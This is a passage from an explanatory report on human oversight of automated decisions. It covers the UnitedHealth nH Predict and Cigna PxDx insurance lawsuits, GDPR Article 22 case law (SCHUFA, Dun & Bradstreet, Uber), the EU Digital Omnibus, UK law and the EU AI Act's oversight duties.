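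The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide coverage in place of doctors. They also allege that managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. If such a target applied to individual patients, employees would have almost no room to override the prediction, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours.

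UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). By its account, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care. If they cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

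UnitedHealth does say that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's progress. This could affect coverage even if the rest of the company's account is true. Suppose two patients recover at the same speed, but nH Predict estimates 14 days for one and 25 for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews around those estimates, the first patient's coverage comes into question eleven days earlier. The doctor may never see the estimate, but it would still affect when they receive the file. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule, and that Medicare expects periodic assessments anyway.

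### Where the nH Predict case stands

The lawsuit began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. That question is narrower than whether the predictions were accurate or whether Lokken needed more care.

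In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records from its internal AI review board, but not nH Predict's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the tool without being able to test it. The public will probably learn less, because the documents will not be publicly available, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

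The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. When UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In the parties' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs proposed to be ready for trial in September 2027, but the court has since moved several deadlines.

Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna faces one in California over PxDx. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of three million people.

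### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which they infer from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied coverage. They may have stronger cases, more persistent doctors or relatives with time to help.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show how little appeals can establish about how often denials are wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. So in every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 10 and upheld about 2, and nobody re-examined the other 88. If we count every reversed denial as an error and every upheld one as correct, the true error rate could be anywhere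 between about 10% and 98%.

The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that insurers reversed about 95% of appealed denials for stays in skilled nursing facilities, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. These rates suggest that many patients should have been approved the first time. The small difference between the two rates gives little reason to blame nH Predict in particular, though the overall figure includes naviHealth's cases and other insurers may use similar tools.

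A Senate investigation cited by the Minnesota court provides stronger circumstantial evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth's reviewers and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the increase alone cannot show which was responsible.

Appeals also cannot make up for a missing review when few people file them. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal had succeeded, the other 95% of denials would have stood without anyone reading the file.

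### Referring only the uncertain cases

Engineers often propose automating the decisions a model is confident about and sending the rest to people. The model attaches a confidence to each answer, such as "not medically necessary, 97%", and the insurer sends any case below a threshold it has chosen to a doctor.

Suppose a model assesses 300,000 claims. It is at least 99% confident about 180,000 of them and gets 1% of those wrong. It is between 90% and 99% confident about another 75,000 and gets 5% of those wrong. It is less than 90% confident about the remaining 45,000 and gets 25% of those wrong. The table shows what different confidence thresholds would mean if doctors spent ten minutes on each file and had two months to finish.

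| Doctors read claims with confidence | Files to read | Doctors needed | Wrong answers nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 45,000 | 23 | 5,550 |
| Below 99% | 120,000 | 63 | 1,800 |
| At any level | 300,000 | 156 | 0 |

The threshold therefore determines how much doctors have to review, so an insurer that wants to pay for only 23 doctors can set it at 90%, regardless of the effect on patients.

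Referring the least certain cases to doctors makes good use of their time. In that group, a doctor who missed nothing would find an error about every 40 minutes. In the most certain group, the same doctor would have to read for almost 17 hours to find one, and few people could stay alert for that long. The least certain group also has only three correct answers for every wrong one, compared with 99 in the most certain group, so review is more likely to reduce errors overall.

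But 1,800 wrong answers still pass through because the model was confident about them. A model calculates its confidence from the same information as its answer, so its confidence may stay high when something is missing. For example, a patient's record may still list a wife at home who died last month. If thousands of similar patients went home after two weeks, the model may be very confident that he can too. Mistakes in past decisions can have the same effect if the model learned from them, as the Dutch benefit model probably did.

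The percentages can also be wrong. "99% confident" is reliable only if someone has checked that about 99 in 100 such answers are correct, and it may become inaccurate when the patients or treatments change. An insurer could check by having doctors read a random 1% of the confident cases. In the example, that is 1,800 files and 300 hours of work, or roughly one more doctor. The doctors should find about 18 errors if the model is as accurate as claimed, and about 90 if its true error rate is 5%. The sample would miss most of the 1,800 errors expected across all the confident cases, so most of the affected patients would get no help from it, but the insurer would learn whether its threshold was safe.

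PxDx cannot refer uncertain cases in this way, because it only checks whether a claim matches the list. Cigna could instead calculate how often independent reviewers reverse denials for each pair of test and diagnosis, then send claims for the pairs with frequent reversals to doctors.

### Laws that leave refusals to doctors

Insurers can also automate approvals but send every proposed refusal to a doctor. The doctor then reviews mistaken refusals even when the system is confident in them, and mistaken approvals cost the insurer money. Care coordinators at naviHealth, who may approve care but not deny it, follow the same principle, and American rules on AI in health insurance increasingly require it.

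California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers' software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so it would also cover a matching list that learns nothing from data. Regulators may inspect the tools.

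The California law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has probably not considered any patient's circumstances, but a regulator would need timing records to prove it. State rules already required medical review when Cigna's doctors were signing PxDx denials. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. European data protection law has its own tests for whether such a signature counts as human involvement.

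State laws like California's can do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law displaces most state regulation of these plans. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. They must consider the individual patient's condition. This guidance addresses the main allegation against UnitedHealth, but a regulator would still have to find out what the doctor relied on.

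In January 2026 the same agency began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, which has rarely required advance approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered counts fewer than 400,000 such reviews there in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage.

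Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. But the companies that employ these clinicians receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. The companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer refusals, which could undermine what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Medicare cannot tell from the savings whether the clinicians were right, because refusing a necessary treatment saves as much as refusing a useless one. To find out, it would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals.

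## European and British data protection law: when a person's involvement counts

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they signed. In Europe, a signature like that might not count as human involvement. The denial would then be a fully automated decision, which an organisation may make only under certain conditions.

Those conditions are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU but replaced it in 2025. The EU institutions are now negotiating changes to the EU version.

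### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave the refusal of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online loan application as another decision the article covers. Marta's payment is frozen, not refused, but the freeze would probably count as significant because she could be evicted while she waits.

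The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a reviewer with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data. A "token gesture" is not enough, so Daniel could not take the decision outside Article 22 with just a click, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Lawyers call this kind of real influence on a decision "meaningful human involvement".

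An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An online lender would usually rely on the contract. Marta's city has no contract with her, and consent from someone who needs the money for rent would hardly be freely given, so the city would need a law authorising automation. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

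If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must set out the safeguards.

If Daniel's review is good enough, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Marta loses her right under Article 22 to have a person look at it again. She could still use the ordinary appeal against a city's decisions, but a lender's customer may have no equivalent. Organisations therefore benefit from claiming that their reviewers have real influence, and outsiders can seldom check whether this is true.

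### SCHUFA: one firm's score, another firm's refusal

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong.

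SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a score could itself be a decision.

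If calculating the score could not count as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of it. The lender that made the decision could not explain the score because SCHUFA had not told it how the calculation worked, and SCHUFA claimed that it had not decided anything itself.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The score therefore affected applicants significantly, even if an employee of the lender sent the refusal letter.

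The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it, so SCHUFA would need one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring could provide one, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores may not be relying strongly on the scores, because loan officers who never saw them might have refused 950 of the same people over their incomes and unpaid debts. A better test is whether decisions change when the score changes and the applicant does not. The fault in Allegheny County's tool provided such a test by accident. A lender could run one deliberately by hiding the score from some loan officers and comparing their decisions with their colleagues'.

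Another difficulty is that the legal status of a score depends on how the agency's customers use it, which the agency may not know. The same score is a decision when one bank follows it automatically and a piece of information when another weighs it against payslips.

The reasoning in SCHUFA could extend beyond credit. In the Dutch childcare case, caseworkers reviewed the selected claims, but the model's selection alone could delay a parent's first payment by a month or more. A parent could now argue that the selection was itself an automated decision. The Court did not rule on that kind of case in SCHUFA, and a judge might consider a short delay insignificant.

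### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. A federal court later confirmed that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to. The dispute then reached the EU Court of Justice.

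In February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

In Marta's case, the city could tell her that a steady income would have brought her score just below the threshold. Removing her address changes would have done the same, so an explanation that mentions only her income would mislead her by omission. But the statement is still true, and Marta can use it to argue that an irregular income is no sign of fraud.

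It is less clear whether such an example describes the principles "actually applied" by 500 decision trees. A points card would meet the Court's standard much more easily, because the city could show Marta the card with her one point for moving house.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. For example, the regulator might inspect the full model, which requires staff who can read it, and decide that the person should learn which data counted against her but should not see the code.

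### Uber: when a reviewer is only symbolic

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal on suspicion of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that employees at its office in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in decisions to close drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing before the closures. In a related ruling on the same day, the court also applied Article 22 to Uber's automated systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares.

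The appeal court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers influenced the decisions. This matters a great deal in practice, because a driver in London cannot find out what an employee in Kraków looked at. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers needs records of what they saw, how long they took and what they were able to change.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary on a training company's website. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and permanently blocked some with low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions.

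The authority says the violations have ended. Uber is appealing and calls the fine disproportionate. It says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

Hennis argues that a company cannot pass this duty to its software supplier, because Article 22 binds whichever organisation makes the decision about the person. That is good advice for buyers, but since the SCHUFA judgment, the supplier of a score may also be making a decision.

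Hennis also proposes that reviewers should override the system often enough to show that they can. A reviewer who has never done so in 10,000 cases deserves scrutiny, but the number of overrides is weak evidence of good review. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals overrode a discriminatory system no more often than a fair one.

### Monitoring, a final choice and repeated interaction

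Courts and regulators have worked out case by case what a reviewer must be able to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question through computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. It describes a program that pauses at certain points for a person to answer a question, then continues using the answer.

They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers leave different results possible. Suppose again that Daniel's overrides revert to "investigate" after an hour. The program asks him a question, but both answers lead to an investigation, so it is not a real query. Being able to stop the program without a result does not make a query real either.

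This gives three types of arrangement.

| Type | What the person can do | Marta's application |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | Daniel can halt the processing of her file but cannot choose another result |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, which settles the result | Daniel chooses between payment and investigation |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, often with no limit fixed in advance | Daniel corrects an income figure, the program rescores the file, and he then tells it to disregard her address changes |

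Under trivial monitoring, the result f(x) depends only on the file x, unless the person stops the program. In an endpoint action, the program turns the file into a question q(x), and the result is the person's answer, h(q(x)). In an involved interaction, later questions can depend on earlier answers, as when Daniel's correction changes the score he sees next.

The mathematics does not account for human limits. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could ask a person twenty yes-or-no questions or present every combination of answers in one list at the end. The two are formally equivalent, but the list would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries.

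The law accepts a person acting only once, at the end of the process, provided that they have the authority, competence and information to make a real choice. Uber's employees in Kraków may well have been able to leave an account open, and Cigna's doctors could presumably have declined to sign a denial, so both had a final choice on paper. The Amsterdam judges asked what Uber's employees had done with that choice, which the design of the process does not show.

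Trivial monitoring is harder to classify because the effect of stopping the program depends on the case. If a reviewer stops Uber's program before it blocks a driver, the driver keeps working, so a stop button may be all the reviewer needs. But if Daniel stops the program before it processes Marta's application, she still has no money. The test in the 2018 guidelines is whether the reviewer can change the decision, so a court would probably accept a stop button more readily in Uber's case than in Marta's.

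Chiodo and colleagues see the most promise in involved interaction, because each question tells the person something about what the program is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But they find that responsibility becomes harder to assign. If Daniel corrects three entries and the program rescores the file each time, a wrong freeze is partly his work and partly the program's.

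When one person makes a single final choice, it is easy, perhaps too easy, to name who is responsible. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the faulty system stays in use. They argue that Article 22 takes too simple a view of these arrangements, as does the oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems.

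### The EU's negotiations over Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. That wording replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. The change may matter less than it seems, because the Court of Justice already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

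The change to the contract exception is more substantial. At present, a lender must show that automation is necessary for the contract, and under the 2018 guidelines it is not necessary if the lender could use effective and less intrusive means. A customer can therefore argue that a lender with fifty loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. The Commission's wording would defeat that argument, because the exception would apply whether or not a person could have made the decision.

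The proposal replaces only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. It would make little difference to Marta, since a benefits office cannot use the contract exception.

The Council, which represents the member states, has shifted its position on Article 22. Its first draft, from February 2026, appeared to remove the changes to the article, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) included a revised passage on Article 22 in its preamble. It restored the language of a right, as Agence Europe noted in *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, but also appeared to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a person could have made. A preamble cannot change a rule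 by itself, but a lender could cite it in court to support a looser reading of "necessary".

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Summaries by SCL (2026), a website on technology law, and The Brussels Times describe its plans for personal data, research, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Neither mentions Article 22, so they don't show whether the Council kept the passage from May. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first.

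The European Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027. A draft report by two of its committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but the full Parliament may decide differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left wants to keep the existing ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. The current Article 22 applies until they do.

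### Britain's new rule

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful. They could use this power to rule out ten-second batch signatures or to accept reviews that are hardly more thorough.

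| | EU law now | Commission's proposal | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an organisation fully automate a significant decision? | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Same three exceptions | Usually yes, with safeguards |
| Does it matter that a person could have decided? | Yes, under the contract exception, according to the 2018 guidelines | No | No |
| Who defines meaningful involvement? | Courts and regulators | Courts and regulators | The Act, which ministers can supplement |

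In Britain, the quality of Daniel's review therefore has less effect on whether the city may automate, but it still determines whether Marta gets the safeguards. The awkward result under Article 22 therefore remains.

In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Experiments on anchoring suggest that reviewers who see the system's score first will find this standard hard to meet.

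Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on their judgement. The committee recommends an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but the government does not have to accept its recommendations.

### Should the rules be looser?

Supporters of the EU package mostly argue that it would lower costs and make the rules clearer. The Commission says its wording for Article 22 would give companies more legal certainty. The marketing federation FEDMA, in *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), calls for simplification that helps European technology companies grow. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the Council's position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times.

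Research on reviewers provides a better argument for looser rules. In many experiments, people who could overrule an accurate system made its decisions worse. If a bank's staff are no better at this than the participants were, requiring an employee to review every loan refusal before it is issued costs money, slows down loans and may produce more errors. It could also encourage token review, because a company required to involve a person will look for the cheapest one. On this view, it would be more honest to automate openly and spend the money on reviewers for contested cases.

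Crick cites a 2022 study by Ben Green that gives this argument some support. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they often depend on abilities that people do not reliably have. He also warned that such policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

But open automation with a right of challenge works only if people use that right. Medicare Advantage patients seldom appealed refusals, although most appeals succeeded. It took several years and a ruling from the EU's highest court to establish what explanation the Austrian woman could demand over a €10 phone contract. Few people would pursue a case that far, and those who lose the most may be the least able to spare the time and money.

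EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Article 22 has some value even when reviewers miss errors, because a company that has to justify automation under one of the exceptions must at least consider, before it refuses anyone, whether it should automate the decision.

Both approaches also require companies to tell people when a machine made the decision. A driver who believes an Uber employee read his file has no reason to ask for human review. According to Hennis, the Dutch authority treated Uber's failure to inform its drivers as a separate violation.

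## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to make oversight possible

European data protection law lets a court decide, after someone complains, whether a reviewer had any real influence on a decision. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties before anyone complains. An organisation that builds a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and an organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people who are able to do it.

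High-risk systems include some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to the position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The program that scores Marta's application would probably count too, because *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations*, a guide for businesses by the company Secure Privacy, lists decisions on benefit eligibility among the high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed the oversight duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody has yet seen how regulators will enforce them.

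### What the vendor must build in

The Act calls an organisation a provider if it develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An organisation that uses a system is a deployer. Marta's city is a deployer and the vendor is the provider. Toeslagen would have been both, because it built and used its own model.

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties, and the current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Marta's vendor could hide the score until Daniel has recorded his own view. It could also instruct the city to have a second caseworker recheck some of his files.

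Oversight must also reduce the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes unintended uses that result from predictable human behaviour. If the vendor sells the score as an aid to careful review but can predict that a caseworker with 80 files a day will simply confirm it, the design arguably has to address that.

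The vendor must supply the system in a way that enables Daniel to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
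- intervene in the system or bring it safely to a halt

The vendor could help Daniel understand the system's limits by telling him that the score works badly for people with several employers. It could help him interpret the output by explaining what the 3 in "Address instability: 3" counts. The Act requires only that he be able to interpret the output, taking into account the tools available, not that the model itself be interpretable. The vendor could therefore keep its 500 decision trees and add a post-hoc explanation.

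Awareness of automation bias is the least demanding item on the list, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. Professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment followed a discriminatory system despite a warning. A vendor that shows Daniel a similar warning every morning might comply with the wording of the requirement while doing little to reduce his bias.

The five abilities do not require Daniel to open every file. The city could let the program freeze payments by itself while he watches a dashboard, as long as he can understand what he sees and reverse a freeze. Article 14 therefore allows a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop, with one exception.

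### Two people for a biometric match

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second person helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about nine. If the same 30 lookalikes fool both, the second check catches none of those errors. Requiring both to agree also rejects more correct matches, 19% of them if each reviewer independently rejects 10%.

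The word "separately" suggests that the second reviewer should not just countersign the first one's answer. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided, so the first judgement can't influence the second.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot grant itself this exception, because the law has to provide for it. But a wrong match in these fields can get someone arrested or deported, so the exception could remove the second reviewer where mistakes can do the most harm.

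Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, would still bar police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match that the software made after the event, for instance from recorded footage. One officer's confirmation might satisfy this rule.

### Marta's application under the Act

Suppose the city buys a new program in 2028, so all the duties apply. The program ranks each day's applicants by risk, and Daniel checks those at the top before the city freezes any payments.

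| Who | What they do | What they need to know | Time set by the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designs the screen and the override, and writes the instructions | Which applicants the program misjudges, and how caseworkers will use it | Before the system goes on sale |
| City | Trains and supports caseworkers, monitors results and keeps logs | The vendor's instructions and the outcomes of past investigations | At least six months for logs |
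| Daniel | Checks files and overrides the ranking where necessary | The program's weak points, and Marta's payslips and tax record | None per file |
| Marta | Can ask for an explanation | That the city used AI to help decide | No deadline for the answer |

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If the vendor supplies a working override button but the city sends every override to a queue that nobody reads, Daniel lacks authority and the city is at fault.

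The city also has to tell Marta that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. The city may not use the system if it discovers that the system is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems. This rule is stricter than the Dutch algorithm register, which was voluntary when it opened.

Some of the city's duties concern patterns that Daniel cannot see. If the city controls the program's input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the system works. If auditors find that honest night workers regularly end up at the top of the ranking, the city may have reason to think that the program endangers people's rights even when caseworkers follow the instructions. If so, it must inform the vendor and the regulator and suspend use. The Act thus requires some institutional oversight, but a city that never checks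 its results by occupation may never have reason to act.

The logs could help a regulator find out how long Daniel had Marta's file open, if the vendor designed them to record it. Six months is a short minimum for this purpose. Nick van Terheyden, for example, did not win his dispute with Cigna until seven months after his blood test. The city must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but the Act leaves that judgement largely to the city.

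The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a file. The vendor could create one indirectly, because the city has to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions specified 20 minutes to check a ranking based on irregular income, 80 such files would take 1,600 minutes, which is more than three caseworkers could do in a working day. But this would make the vendor's product look more expensive than a rival product with instructions that required only "sufficient time". Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, and a city that gives Daniel six minutes per file will probably cite that freedom.

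### An explanation for the person affected

If the city freezes Marta's payment on the basis of the ranking, Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The city must give her this explanation, so it needs a vendor that will provide enough information to do so.

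According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, this right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but it could fill a gap in data protection law. Marta loses the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR if Daniel reviews her file properly, whereas Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output even if a person made the final choice.

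BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Marta would therefore need to be told that her changing income and house moves put her near the top of the ranking. A letter stating that "an automated tool supported our caseworker" would describe the system's role but give her nothing to dispute. Even a good explanation does not oblige the city to reconsider, so she would still need an ordinary appeal.

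### Can people have the abilities the Act names?

The first argument for the Act is that it requires designers to plan for the person who will oversee the system. Under Article 14, a provider may not sell a high-risk system and leave the customer to work out how anyone could supervise it. The Act also requires oversight in addition to its other requirements for high-risk systems, particularly to address risks that remain after the provider has met them, so a provider cannot excuse a badly tested model by promising that caseworkers will catch its mistakes.

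Critics object that a law can list abilities that people don't have. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that there is no evidence that human oversight works. There is some, since Allegheny's call workers made up for many wrong scores, but the laboratory results are much less encouraging. An overseer who is supposed to have all five of the abilities listed in the Act may still override more correct outputs than wrong ones.

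In a September 2025 paper, the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, examines common beliefs about oversight and uses real cases to reject many of them. It does not offer a legal interpretation of the Act. It chose the cases because oversight failed in them, so they can't show how often oversight fails, but several involve public bodies making decisions like the one about Marta.

One of these beliefs is that reviewers can override a system because the rules allow it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Article 26 would rule out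 the prohibition, since an adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks the authority the article requires. The article would be harder to use against a manager who only discouraged overrides.

Effective oversight also requires reviewers who want to achieve its purpose. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices. According to the EDPS, they in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

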